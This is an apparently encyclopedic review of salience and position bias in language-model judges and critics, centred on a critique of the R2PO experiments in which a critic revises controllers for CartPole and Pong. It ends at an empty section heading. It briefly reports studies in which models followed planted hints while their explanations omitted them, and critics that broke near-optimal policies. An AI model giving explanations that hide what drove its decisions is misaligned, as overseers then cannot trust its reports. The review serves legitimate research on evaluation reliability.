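# Salience bias in language-model judges and critics that review several outputs at once

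## What it means for a judge or critic to overweight one output

Developers ask large language models (LLMs) to grade answers, choose the better of two chatbot replies, rank search results, and work out why a software agent keeps failing at the same task. In many of these jobs the model reads several outputs in a single prompt, and one may stand out because it fails badly, runs much longer than the others, or includes an impressive-looking citation. *Salience bias* is the tendency to give a conspicuous output, or a conspicuous feature of one, more weight than its frequency or relevance warrants. In *position bias*, a related and better-studied problem, the verdict depends on where an output appears in the prompt.

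An *LLM judge* scores, compares or ranks outputs. A *critic* reads outputs and says what to change, or makes the change itself. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat critics as one kind of judge, alongside graders, verifiers and reward models. They define an evaluation broadly enough to cover all of these roles, as whatever the model generates from the material under review combined with a context, usually a prompt template. The evaluation may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The difference between judges and critics still matters for bias, because overweighting one output makes a judge rank the outputs wrongly but can also lead a critic to damage something that was working.

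### The formats of review

In *pointwise* judging, the model reads one output alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the model explains its reasoning and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. No other output can distract the judge, though a feature inside the answer still can. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Justice or Prejudice?* that contextual factors easily sway an absolute score when the judge has no reference answer.

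In *pairwise* judging, a model compares two outputs. In one template reproduced in a survey by Gu and colleagues, the judge reads a news article and two summaries, then chooses the better one, "Summary 0" or "Summary 1". Other versions allow a tie, or distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. Models agree with people more closely on such choices than on scores, according to the same survey, which helps explain why so much research on bias uses pairs.

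Judging three or more outputs together is called *listwise* judging. The judge may have to name the best of four completions, as in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), or put a whole list in order. Much of the appeal is that it is faster and cheaper than comparing outputs in pairs. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 items from an engineering problem. Judging every pair took 105 model calls and about 42 minutes, and cost 47 cents. A single listwise call took 98 seconds and cost 2 cents, and its ranking matched the reference ranking about equally well (a correlation of 0.864, against 0.854 for pairs). However, the 15 items were hand-picked, which makes them an easy case. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as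 Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the models it tested with fewer than 40 billion parameters had trouble producing a valid ranking of even four outputs.

The fourth format resembles a list, but here a critic may read several rollouts of the *same* policy to find out what is wrong with it. A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy or agent on a task, recorded as a trace. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026) describes a system of this kind, R2PO. A language model proposes parameters for a simple controller, a simulator runs the controller 20 times, and a second call to the same model, acting as critic, reads evidence from those runs and revises the parameters. In one variant, the evidence is the traces of the best, worst and median runs. The tasks include CartPole, in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to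 keep a pole upright and can earn at most 500 points per run.

The results of this kind of review are usually put to further use. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) mentions two uses for pairwise judgments, automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback. Listwise rankings can also become training rewards, and *EvoRS* (2026) lists the full ranking, a top-k selection and a rank-normalized score as possible signals. A single prompt can ask for both a comparison and a critique. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge compares a model's answer with a high-quality reference, then critiques only the model's answer for a second model that is not given the reference. The prompt warns against position bias and length bias. If the warning fails, the distortion reaches the second model as ordinary advice, with nothing to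 show that it came from a biased comparison.

### What a fair review would weigh

Calling an output overweighted implies that some other weight would have been right. A fair review weights each output by how often its behaviour occurs and how much it costs. For repeated runs of one policy this can be written down exactly, because Abu Hara and colleagues define the value of a policy as its expected return (the average total reward it would earn over endless runs) and estimate that value by averaging $K = 20$ rollouts. If $R_i$ is the return of rollout $i$, any review of the $K$ rollouts amounts to a weighted mean

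$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i R_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i = 1,$$

and the fair weights are $w_i = 1/K$. A behaviour that turns up in $m$ of the runs then carries a total weight of $m/K$, which is its observed frequency, while its cost enters through the returns. A review with salience bias has weights that rise with conspicuousness. Give each rollout a conspicuousness $s_i > 0$ and the weights become

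$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j}.$$

The resulting error, $\sum_i (w_i - 1/K)R_i$, equals $K$ times the covariance between the weights and the returns. Uneven attention therefore doesn't distort the average if how much an output stands out is unrelated to its return. The policy looks worse than it is when failures stand out, and better when successes do.

In an invented example, a critic reviews 20 CartPole runs, of which 19 score 500 and one scores 100. With equal weights, the average is 480. If the failed run stands out so much that the critic gives it five times the weight of each other run, its share of the total weight rises from 1/20 to 5/24 and the estimate falls to about 417. If it gets half the total weight, the estimate falls to 300, and a controller that needs hardly any work seems to need rebuilding.

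When a critic overweights one failure, the damage shows up in the edit it proposes. Repairing the failure completely would add 400 points to one run in 20, which raises the mean by 20 points. If the edit also lowers the score of each of the other runs by more than about 21 points, the policy ends up worse than before. A critic focused on the failure tends to overlook this risk to the other runs.

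The weights $w_i$ are a description that researchers have to infer from verdicts, edits or written reasons, because no model outputs them. They also depend on which runs the critic is shown. If it sees only the best, the worst and the median, a model that treats the three traces evenly gives the worst one a weight of 1/3, where the fair weight was 1/20. Some of the overweighting then comes from the selection and would occur even with an impartial reader who took the sample at face value.

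In pairwise and listwise judging, the outputs compete, so the judge has no reason to average them and the 1/K rule does not apply. The verdict should instead depend only on the qualities that the task asks about. Ye and colleagues test this by adding an irrelevant feature, such as an invented citation, to one of the two answers and checking whether the verdict stays the same, as it should for an unbiased judge.

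### When the worst case deserves the attention

Sometimes a reviewer should focus on the one bad run, but a rare, severe failure needs no extra weight as long as the reward reflects its severity. Suppose the odd run out in the CartPole example had scored −10,000 instead of losing 400 points. The mean of the 20 runs would be −25, and the failure would dominate the assessment even with equal weights.

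A reward often does not reflect how serious each failure is. An agent that tidies a company's files may earn one point per finished job and zero for any failure, whether it timed out or deleted the archive. A critic that passes over six timeouts to write about the deletion is then right to do so, because the deletion is worse even though the reward scores all seven failures the same.

The objective may also be something other than the average. Someone who wants a guarantee about the worst outcome gives the lowest return a weight of $w_i = 1$. Someone who cares about the worst fifth of cases gives each of the four lowest runs in 20 a weight of 1/4 and the rest nothing. Equal weights would be wrong for either objective. Salience bias is therefore relative to an objective, and the R2PO experiments can attribute it to the critic because their objective is explicitly the mean return.

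Twenty runs are also a small sample. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 25 per cent (the exact 95 per cent interval), and a fault that occurs once in a hundred runs will be absent from about four out of five batches of 20. A careful reviewer who sees a strange failure may reasonably want to see more runs, which is different from rewriting the policy immediately.

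### Salience and recency, in several senses

The literature does not use these words consistently, and a reader who pools the results by name will mix up different phenomena.

In CoBBLEr, the 2023 benchmark by Koo and colleagues, "salience bias" means a preference for answers because of their length, usually the longer ones. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had already called much the same thing verbosity bias, a name still in use. CoBBLEr has a separate category, "attentional bias", for irrelevant remarks such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples", which is closer to what most people would call a salient distraction. Abu Hara and colleagues use "salience bias" for a critic that overweights the worst rollout even when most rollouts went well. This is a special case of the definition above, since a critic could also overweight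 a spectacular success.

A third usage concerns how models answer single questions, with no set of outputs to review. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) study questions with a misleading surface detail. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, some models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. The best of the 12 models they tested avoided such traps 54.8 per cent of the time, on questions the researchers had selected because they cause failures. This is evidence that explicit details can keep a model from using knowledge it otherwise has.

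"Recency" has two meanings in this research. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use *primacy* for a preference for the candidate shown first and *recency* for a preference for the one shown last, and both words have those meanings here. Other researchers use "recency" for a preference for whatever carries a recent date. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, attached invented publication dates to passages and measured how a model's ranking changed. In their pairwise test, only the dates changed between rounds, so the passages' positions cannot explain a reversal. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, likewise label one answer as coming from 1950 and the other from 2025. A judge can easily have one of these biases without the other.

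These terms come from psychology. In *Point of View and Perceptions of Causality* (1975), Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske seated observers around a conversation and found that they credited more influence to whichever speaker they were facing. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judge the frequency of something by how easily examples come to mind. Their participants thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, when the reverse is true. The serial position effect comes from memory research, where Bennet Murdock's *The Serial Position Effect of Free Recall* (1962) showed that people recall the first and last words of a list better than those in the middle. *SCOPE* (2025) draws a parallel between this effect and language models, some of which favour the first option in a multiple-choice question and some the last.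 However, using the same name for an effect in people and in models is not evidence that it has the same mechanism in both. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* reports that order effects in people depend on whether they update a belief during the evidence or only after it, and that many models diverge from the human pattern.

### What each kind of evidence can show

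The most obvious way to detect that a critic is overweighting one rollout is to read its explanation. Abu Hara and colleagues searched their critic's written reasoning for mentions of the worst rollout and checked whether the reward then fell. Such coded logs link a particular diagnosis to a particular *harmful revision*, meaning an edit after which the mean reward is lower, but they do not establish that the diagnosis caused the harm. A high rate of mentions among harmful revisions is also hard to interpret without the rate among helpful revisions.

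A judge's explanation can also omit a cue that affected its verdict. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the labels "1950" and "2025" between two answers to factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Two other models mentioned the date in roughly half of their explanations, and their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points, so a judge that acknowledges a cue has not necessarily corrected for it.

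Ablations, which change one part of a system and measure the effect, give better evidence of what causes a difference. If researchers replace the trace of the worst run with a count of failures and hold everything else fixed, they can attribute a difference in reward to the evidence the critic received. The attribution is weaker if they change several parts at once. They also can't tell from the reward alone whether the critic weighed the runs better or just made smaller edits.

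Planted-feature experiments, like those of Ye and colleagues, let the researcher control the cue, but their results depend on the design. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) points out that Ye and colleagues' test data always puts the better answer first, so a judge that simply prefers the first position would look accurate. Their padding also goes only on the worse answer. The later study therefore pads the better answer as well, which helps separate a preference for length from ordinary errors of judgment. Even a clean result leaves open whether a real failure in a real trace affects a judge in the same way as an artificial cue.

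Swapping the order of two answers is the cleanest of these tests, because it changes only their positions. The usual measure is *position consistency*, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after the swap. This needs a baseline, because even a judge that tossed a coin each time, and so had no position bias, would be consistent on only half of the pairs. It would choose the first-shown answer both times on a quarter of them and the last-shown answer both times on the remaining quarter. A lean towards one position beyond these rates indicates bias. The test can't detect an output that dominates because of its content, since such an output wins from either position.

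Tests with longer lists are closer to practice but less controlled, because adding items changes the length of the prompt and the difficulty of the task as well as the number of positions. Studies of whole systems in use are even closer to practice and even less controlled. They can show whether a review loop produces better or worse results than an alternative, which is what a developer needs to know, but a loop has so many parts that researchers can rarely trace a bad result to one overweighted output.

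## What critics' written reasoning shows when they review several rollouts

The claim that critics fixate on the worst rollout rests mainly on a May 2026 preprint by Abu Hara and colleagues. The preprint's main evidence is a count of harmful revisions in which the critic's explanation mentioned the worst rollout.

### How R2PO proposes and revises a policy

R2PO adjusts small controllers. The CartPole controller has ten numbers. Eight are weights that turn the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed into one score for pushing left and another for pushing right. The other two are constants added to those scores, and the controller makes whichever push scores higher. The Pong controller has 18 numbers because it tracks five quantities and chooses among three paddle moves. In this version of Pong, the opponent never misses. The controller earns a point each time it returns the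 ball, and the game ends after its first miss or third return, so the best possible score is 3.

At the start of each iteration, the language model proposes a set of numbers as settings for a controller. Its prompt presents the task as finding the maximum of a mathematical function and lists the settings already tried with their mean rewards, but doesn't describe how those controllers behaved. After 20 rollouts of the proposed controller, the critic revises the numbers in a second call. The simulator then runs the revised controller 20 times, and the program keeps the revision if its mean reward is at least as high as the original's. The program adds the version it keeps to the list in the next iteration's prompt. A full run has 100 iterations, for a total of 200 model calls and 4,000 games. Every call used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters.

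The last step, *keep-best selection*, limits the harm a bad revision can do. A harmful revision wastes a model call and 20 games, but the next iteration builds on the original instead. The counts below are therefore counts of bad proposals, which would take effect in a system that adopted every revision.

In the ThreeTraj variant, the critic receives the best, worst and median rollouts. Abu Hara and colleagues expected this range of behaviour to help it distinguish systematic faults from accidents. The critic must also propose a revision every time, whereas in the full R2PO system it is told to change little or nothing when a policy is already strong. The paper includes the critic's prompts for the full system but not for ThreeTraj, so readers can't check how the prompt introduced the three rollouts. The critic's replies refer to "the worst rollout" and "the median and best rollouts", which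 suggests that the rollouts were labelled that way.

### What the coding counted

The researchers coded 2,000 ThreeTraj decisions, 1,000 on each game, from ten runs of 100 iterations. They counted a revision as a case of salience bias when it met three conditions:

1. The critic's explanation explicitly mentioned the worst rollout.
2. The worst rollout scored below the median rollout.
3. The revised policy had a lower mean reward than the original.

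They also tried loosening the second condition to require only that the worst rollout scored below the best and no higher than the median. This version includes cases where the worst score was also the typical score.

| | CartPole | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions coded | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful revisions | 304 | 323 |
| Harmful revisions that met the strict conditions | 233 (76.6%) | 101 (31.3%) |
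| Harmful revisions that met the looser conditions | 233 (76.6%) | 261 (80.8%) |

Under the strict conditions, the critic's measured rate of fixation is more than twice as high on CartPole as on Pong, mostly because of how the games are scored. A CartPole run can score any whole number of steps up to 500, so the lowest of 20 runs is nearly always below the median, and it was in all 304 harmful revisions. The second condition therefore excluded none of them, and the 76.6 per cent is just the share whose explanation mentioned the worst rollout. A worst run that scored 490 against a median of 495 would have counted as an outlier.

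Pong has only four possible scores, so ties are common. In 61.5 per cent of the harmful Pong revisions, the worst rollout scored the same as the median, so about half or more of the 20 runs did that badly. A critic that discusses such a run is describing the policy's normal behaviour, and the strict conditions rightly leave these cases out.

Setting them aside leaves about 124 harmful Pong revisions in which the worst rollout was below the median. The critic cited the worst rollout in 101 of those (about 81 per cent). In the other 199 or so, where the worst score was typical, it did so about 80 per cent of the time. So the critic cited the worst rollout about as often on Pong as on CartPole, and about equally often whether the failure was typical or unusual.

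That flat rate fits salience bias, since a critic that weighted runs by their frequency should rely less on a rare failure than on a common one. But the rate could also be flat if the model mentioned the worst rollout in most of its explanations simply because it was given three labelled traces to discuss.

A second analysis of the Pong data gets closer to the question. Abu Hara and colleagues sorted all 1,000 revisions by how the three rollouts compared, and worked out the average change in reward for each group:

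| Scores of the three rollouts on Pong | Revisions | Mean change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worst equal to median, best higher | 491 | +0.62 |
| Median equal to best, worst lower | 382 | −0.35 |
| All three different | 127 | −0.09 |

The critic's revisions improved the policy on average when the worst rollout was typical, and damaged it on average when the other two rollouts were both better. This comparison is stronger evidence than the count of citations because it includes both helpful and harmful revisions and groups them by what the critic saw, not by how the edit turned out.

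However, the critic's revisions were harmful less often in the cases where the worst rollout should have misled it. In the two sets of figures combined, about 24 per cent of revisions were harmful when the worst score was below the median (124 of 509), against about 40 per cent when it was typical (199 of 491). The average in the below-median cases was still negative because the harmful revisions lost so many points. The 509 revisions lost about 145 points in total, so the 124 harmful ones must have lost more than 1.1 points each on average, in a game with a maximum of 3.

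One reason for this pattern is how much room the policy has to improve, regardless of how a critic weighs evidence. When at least half of the runs fail, there is plenty of room, and one good edit can make up for several bad ones. But if most runs already do as well as the best one, an edit can usually improve the policy only a little and could make it much worse.

### Three revisions of strong policies

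The researchers print three ThreeTraj revisions in full. In one of them, a Pong controller had a mean reward of 2.95 over twenty rollouts, and the critic saw three that scored 2, 3 and 3. The twenty rollouts earned 59 of a possible 60 points, so 19 must have scored 3 and one must have scored 2. The imperfect rollout was therefore a third of the critic's sample, though only a twentieth of all the rollouts. Even a critic that weighted the three traces equally, with no other information, would have estimated the mean at 2.67 and the shortfall from a perfect score at 0.33, nearly seven times the true shortfall of 0.05.

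The critic observed that in the worst rollout "the policy never moved", concluded that the weights for staying still were too strong, and changed six of the 18 numbers. The mean reward fell by 2.80 points to 0.15, a loss 56 times as large as the 0.05 points the edit could have gained at most. If every failed edit lost that much and nothing filtered out the failures, revising this policy would raise the expected reward only if the chance of making it perfect were above 98 per cent.

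The explanation is also wrong that the paddle never moved, since it had returned the ball twice. The critic also remarked that the reward "only reaches 3.0" in the better rollouts and proposed more movement to raise it, although 3 is the maximum. It may have edited the policy partly because it misunderstood the scoring, so the worst rollout may not fully explain the edit, even in the researchers' leading example.

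Another Pong controller fell from 2.75 to 0.15. The critic described the problem as a "rare failure case seen only in rollout 17" and claimed that its change would avoid over-fitting to it, but it rebuilt the whole pattern of weights. This is perhaps the most telling of the three cases, because the critic apparently recognised that the failure was uncommon and still changed the policy. However, it also attributed the new weights to the two successful rollouts and to an earlier setting that had averaged 2.90. The text doesn't show which of these reasons, if any, determined the weights.

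The third case has the largest drop in the analysis. A CartPole controller averaged 497.30, and its worst, median and best rollouts scored 446, 500 and 500. The missing points again come from a single run, since losing 54 points in one of 20 runs puts the mean 2.70 short of 500. The critic said the controller switched direction too readily in the worst rollout, and adjusted five numbers. The mean then dropped to 9.55, meaning the pole fell almost at once.

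At least three of those five adjustments were only 0.2, on a scale from −6 to 6. Fixation on the worst rollout could explain why the critic edited a nearly perfect controller at all, but not why such small changes ruined it. In the full system, where the critic is given the median trace and some statistics but no trace of the worst run, another small edit lowered a CartPole controller's score from 436.05 to 173.30. Abu Hara and colleagues attributed that drop to the model hallucinating numbers, which may also have contributed to the collapse from 497.30.

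### Whether the worst rollout caused the harm

In their abstract, Abu Hara and colleagues write that fixation on a single failure "explains" 76.6 per cent of harmful revisions on CartPole. Their count can't establish that, because it leaves out the other 696 CartPole revisions, which did no harm. They don't report how many of those also cited a worst rollout that scored below the median. Depending on the missing number, the same 233 cases could point in opposite directions:

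| Harmless revisions that cited such a rollout (hypothetical) | Share harmful among revisions that cited it | Share harmful among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 348 of 696 (50%) | 40% | 17% |
| 533 of 696 (76.6%) | 30% | 30% |
| 626 of 696 (90%) | 27% | 50% |

If half of the harmless revisions cited the worst rollout, revisions that cited it were more than twice as likely to be harmful as those that didn't. If 76.6 per cent did, the two groups were equally likely to be harmful. If 90 per cent did, revisions that didn't cite it were more likely to be harmful. The logs that the researchers searched for harmful revisions must also contain the harmless ones, so they could find the actual percentage without running new experiments.

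Even if the number favoured them, as in the top row, the result would be hard to interpret, because being near the maximum reward could produce both the citation and the harm. If a controller succeeds in 19 runs out of 20 and the critic has to change something, the failed run is the obvious one to mention. Almost any real change to such a controller is also likely to make it worse, whatever the critic's reasons. Random edits of the same size might do just as much damage, but the researchers didn't include them for comparison.

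Many of the harmful revisions broke a near-optimal policy. Abu Hara and colleagues put 186 ThreeTraj revisions on CartPole in this category, which is 18.6 per cent of all revisions and about 61 per cent of the 304 harmful ones. On Pong, the category covers 6 per cent of all revisions and about 19 per cent of the harmful ones.

Chance adds to the problem because the third condition counts any fall in the mean, however small. Suppose a Pong controller scores 3 in 95 per cent of its games and 2 in the rest. If one of its first 20 games is imperfect and the critic then makes an edit that has no effect on play, two or more of the next 20 games will still be imperfect about 26 per cent of the time. The coding would record each of those cases as a harmful revision, and as salience bias if the critic had mentioned the worst rollout. The researchers attribute less than 1 per cent of episodes to pure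 chance, but that estimate comes from another variant and covers only identical revisions that earned different rewards, not small edits whose effect was lost in the noise. Chance can't, however, account for a fall from 497.30 to 9.55.

Models also make bad revisions when no conspicuous failure distracts them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how people and language models revise answers. The models revised more often than people, but their harmful revisions were about as common as their helpful ones. They were also much more likely to revise someone else's answer than their own. A critic in R2PO is in a similar position, since its prompt presents the policy as an optimizer's suggestion.

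*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined a parallel case in programming, 530 repairs in which five frontier models fixed a nearly correct program but changed far more of it than the fix required. The models behaved as though they had been asked for robust code, adding defensive checks or replacing the way data moved through the program. Explicitly telling them to preserve the original code helped. ThreeTraj had no equivalent instruction, so some of what looks like fixation on a failure could be a general tendency to rewrite.

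### Whether a cited rollout drove the edit

The coding treats the critic's explanation as a guide to what influenced it. But in the printed replies, the critic gives the new parameters before the explanation, so the text that the researchers searched could be an after-the-fact justification for numbers the critic had already chosen.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify its choice. The models usually adopted the suggestion and gave reasons for it, but their explanations rarely mentioned that it had influenced them. In one case, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value that would produce a 4.

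Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight models that write out preliminary reasoning before they answer. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, he searched for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the words appeared in the preliminary reasoning but not in the answer. One of the models was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the R2PO critic. Its preliminary reasoning mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of the 819 cases where it followed one, but its answers never did. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, so answers may omit the hint slightly less often than these figures suggest.

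Given these findings, the ThreeTraj count could be too low if the critic left out real influences, since some of the 71 harmful CartPole revisions that never mentioned the worst rollout may have been reactions to it. The count could also be too high if the critic invented plausible reasons. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models know what their decisions depend on by asking them to edit a text in a way that would change their own decision about it. Larger models did better, so the critic's size is also a concern. Some prompts made the explanations look more convincing to people while making them less accurate.

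Even if the worst rollout did drive an edit, the critic may have given it the right amount of attention but misunderstood what went wrong. *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reflect on their failures, separates noticing a failure, locating the step where it happened and diagnosing its cause. Agents that got all three right were better at avoiding the failure later. Correctly locating the step was not enough by itself, and was associated with *less* success. The first Pong case looks similar, since the critic picked out the only imperfect run and then misdiagnosed it. A more capable critic or a clearer trace would help with a bad diagnosis, but correcting overweighting would require better information about how often the failure occurs.

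A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the edit changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that runs this kind of test on many kinds of odd model behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that produces random numbers and stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The researchers suspected that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When they renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. They base their evaluations on the measured effects of such changes and don't treat a written explanation as established, even when it sounds compelling.

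The same method would work on a logged ThreeTraj decision. A researcher could replace the worst trace with a second typical one, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and generate 30 revisions from each version. If the critic stopped changing the parameters it had identified as the cause of the failure, the worst trace was probably responsible for those edits. If it kept making much the same changes, the explanation was wrong. Abu Hara and colleagues compared whole variants of the system that gave the critic different evidence, but didn't test individual decisions this way.

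It is also unclear how far the pattern extends. The researchers ran R2PO on ten tasks but coded ThreeTraj's decisions on only two, CartPole and Pong, which they chose because a critic that received more information had done worse there than one that received less. That is a sensible way to look for the cause, but it is likely to overstate how common the pattern is. All of the decisions came from one 20-billion-parameter model, so a stronger critic might behave differently.

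The 2,000 decisions come from 20 runs, and within a run each proposal builds on the results of earlier ones, so the decisions are not independent. A run that produced a nearly perfect controller early could contribute dozens of harmful revisions to much the same policy.

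## What changes when the critic is shown different evidence

If a conspicuous failure misleads critics, hiding it from them should lead to better revisions. Abu Hara and colleagues compared three versions of R2PO whose critics saw different evidence about a batch of 20 rollouts. All three used keep-best selection and the same budget of model calls and games.

The RepTraj critic reads only the trace of the rollout whose score is closest to the batch mean, instead of the best, worst and median traces that the ThreeTraj critic reads. Both critics must always propose a revision.

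In full R2PO, the critic reads the median trace and aggregate statistics: the mean, lowest and highest reward, the same three figures for run length, and counts of successes and failures. The prompt also includes a rule that the critic should prefer no change, or at most one very small edit, once a policy's mean reward reaches a threshold (480 on CartPole, 2.8 on Pong). The researchers decided against showing all 20 traces because the full set would usually overflow the prompt and had led to incoherent edits in pilot tests.

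### Results with and without the worst rollout

The researchers analysed 1,000 revisions per version on each of the two games:

| | RepTraj | ThreeTraj | Full R2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CartPole** | | | |
| Mean change in reward per revision | +16.0 | +5.6 | +45.3 |
| Mean edit distance | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Harmful revisions | 29.3% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Harmful edits to near-optimal policies | 13.3% | 18.6% | 2.1% |
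| **Pong** | | | |
| Mean change in reward per revision | +0.64 | +0.16 | +0.87 |
| Mean edit distance | 6.2 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Harmful revisions | 28.8% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Harmful edits to near-optimal policies | 10.5% | 6.0% | 0.6% |

Full R2PO did best on every measure, but its critic differs from the others in several ways. The comparison between RepTraj and ThreeTraj is more direct evidence about the worst rollout. It partly fits the salience account, since the ThreeTraj critic had more information but made larger edits that helped less on average.

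The rates of harmful revisions fit less well, because they were almost the same in the two versions. The gaps of 1.1 and 3.5 percentage points wouldn't be statistically significant even if the decisions were independent, which they aren't. If the gaps are real, switching from RepTraj to ThreeTraj added only about 4 per cent of ThreeTraj's harmful revisions on CartPole and 11 per cent on Pong. These are net figures, since the extra traces could have caused some harmful revisions and prevented others. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that fixation on the worst rollout explains 76.6 per cent of the harm on CartPole.

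If harmful revisions were about equally common, the difference in mean change must come mostly from the size of the harm or from smaller improvements. The ThreeTraj revision that took a CartPole controller from 497.30 to 9.55 lowered the average over 1,000 revisions by about half a point by itself. About 21 drops of that size would account for the whole gap between +16.0 and +5.6.

ThreeTraj damaged near-optimal policies more often than RepTraj on CartPole but less often on Pong. One possible reason is that the two critics received different numbers of near-optimal policies. ThreeTraj's average reward was higher than RepTraj's on CartPole and lower on Pong, so it probably received more of these policies in the first game and fewer in the second. The researchers don't report how many each critic received, which would be needed to compare the rates fairly.

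The mean rewards on all ten tasks are more favourable to ThreeTraj. AlwaysCritic, in the first column, is RepTraj without keep-best selection. Higher numbers are better, even when they are negative.

| | AlwaysCritic | RepTraj | ThreeTraj | Full R2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nim (taking sticks from a pile) | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maze | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
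| CartPole | 377.65 | 416.15 | 432.08 | 474.67 |
| MountainCar | −188.07 | −169.98 | −162.48 | −147.84 |
| MountainCar, continuous version | −130.71 | −93.85 | −29.88 | 81.61 |
| Pong | 1.86 | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.51 |
| Swimmer | 111.45 | 170.04 | 109.56 | 260.35 |
| Inverted pendulum | 141.41 | 380.19 | 194.25 | 756.08 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 99.11 | 132.96 | 100.07 | 158.51 |

ThreeTraj beat RepTraj on the first six tasks and lost on the other four, a split that could easily arise by chance. The researchers tested R2PO against older methods for statistical significance but didn't test its variants against one another. Applying the same test (Welch's t-test) to the variants' means and standard deviations gives a significant difference between RepTraj and ThreeTraj on FrozenLake and a borderline one on Nim, both in ThreeTraj's favour. Neither is significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

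CartPole shows how ThreeTraj could have worse revisions and still end up with a higher reward. Because of keep-best selection, a collapse to 9.55 lowers the average change but not the reward of the policy the system keeps. An occasional large improvement therefore helps the system, even if the other attempts are terrible.

The three tasks at the top of the table may also suit ThreeTraj because of the kind of policy they use. A policy for Maze or FrozenLake lists one action for each position, so a critic shown a failed run can change only the action at the position where it went wrong. In one FrozenLake example from full R2PO, the critic detected that the agent kept moving between two squares and changed the action at one of them, and the mean reward rose from 0.45 to 0.70. The critic can't make such a local change to a CartPole controller, because each of the controller's ten numbers affects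 its actions in many situations. Overcorrecting for one failure may therefore do more harm in CartPole, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

### What else differed between the versions

The three kinds of evidence differ in more than how they summarize the current rollouts, which is the only difference Abu Hara and colleagues describe. RepTraj's critic also receives trajectories from earlier iterations, while the other two critics receive only earlier rewards. This extra history could have helped RepTraj by showing what had worked before, or hurt it by making the prompt longer and more confusing.

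RepTraj also doesn't reliably keep unusual failures from the critic. Suppose 17 of 20 CartPole runs get a perfect score of 500, one scores 450 and two score 100. The mean is 457.5, so RepTraj shows the critic the run that scored 450, whereas the median rollout would have been a perfect run. A critic that has to revise the policy after reading an unrepresentative trace can make much the same mistake as one that focuses too much on the worst of three. This could partly explain why the two versions have similar rates of harmful revisions, and it makes RepTraj a poor control for the effect of seeing a failure.

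Full R2PO differs from ThreeTraj mainly in removing the best and worst traces, adding statistics, and adding the leave-alone rule. R2PO's prompt also includes instructions to keep changes focused, to avoid overfitting when the success rate is high, and to prefer adjustments of 1.0 or less to each number, which ThreeTraj's prompt may not have included. R2PO's small edits could come from any of these differences. A critic that follows an instruction to change nothing will have a low average edit distance however it weighs the evidence.

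The researchers credit R2PO with a sixfold drop in harmful edits to near-optimal CartPole policies and a seventeenfold drop on Pong. Both figures compare it with RepTraj, whose critic isn't given the worst rollout as a separate example. They show that full R2PO is much safer, but not that removing the worst trace made it safer. Testing ThreeTraj with the statistics, the rule, or both added would have helped separate the effects.

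The mean change in reward is also an imperfect measure of how well a critic reads rollouts, because it depends on how bad the first proposal was and on what the critic can copy. In one Pong example, full R2PO's critic raised a controller's reward from 0.05 to 3.00. Its explanation mentions that the paddle hardly moved in the median rollout. But the explanation also describes a simple rule from earlier successful controllers, which compared the paddle's height with the ball's, and says the critic chose weights of 0.9 because earlier attempts had used 1.0 and 1.2. Scaling all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which move scores highest, so the critic had restored a known solution in a slightly different form. It could have found that solution in the list of past controllers and rewards, which the critic receives in all three versions.

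### What the leave-alone rule contributes

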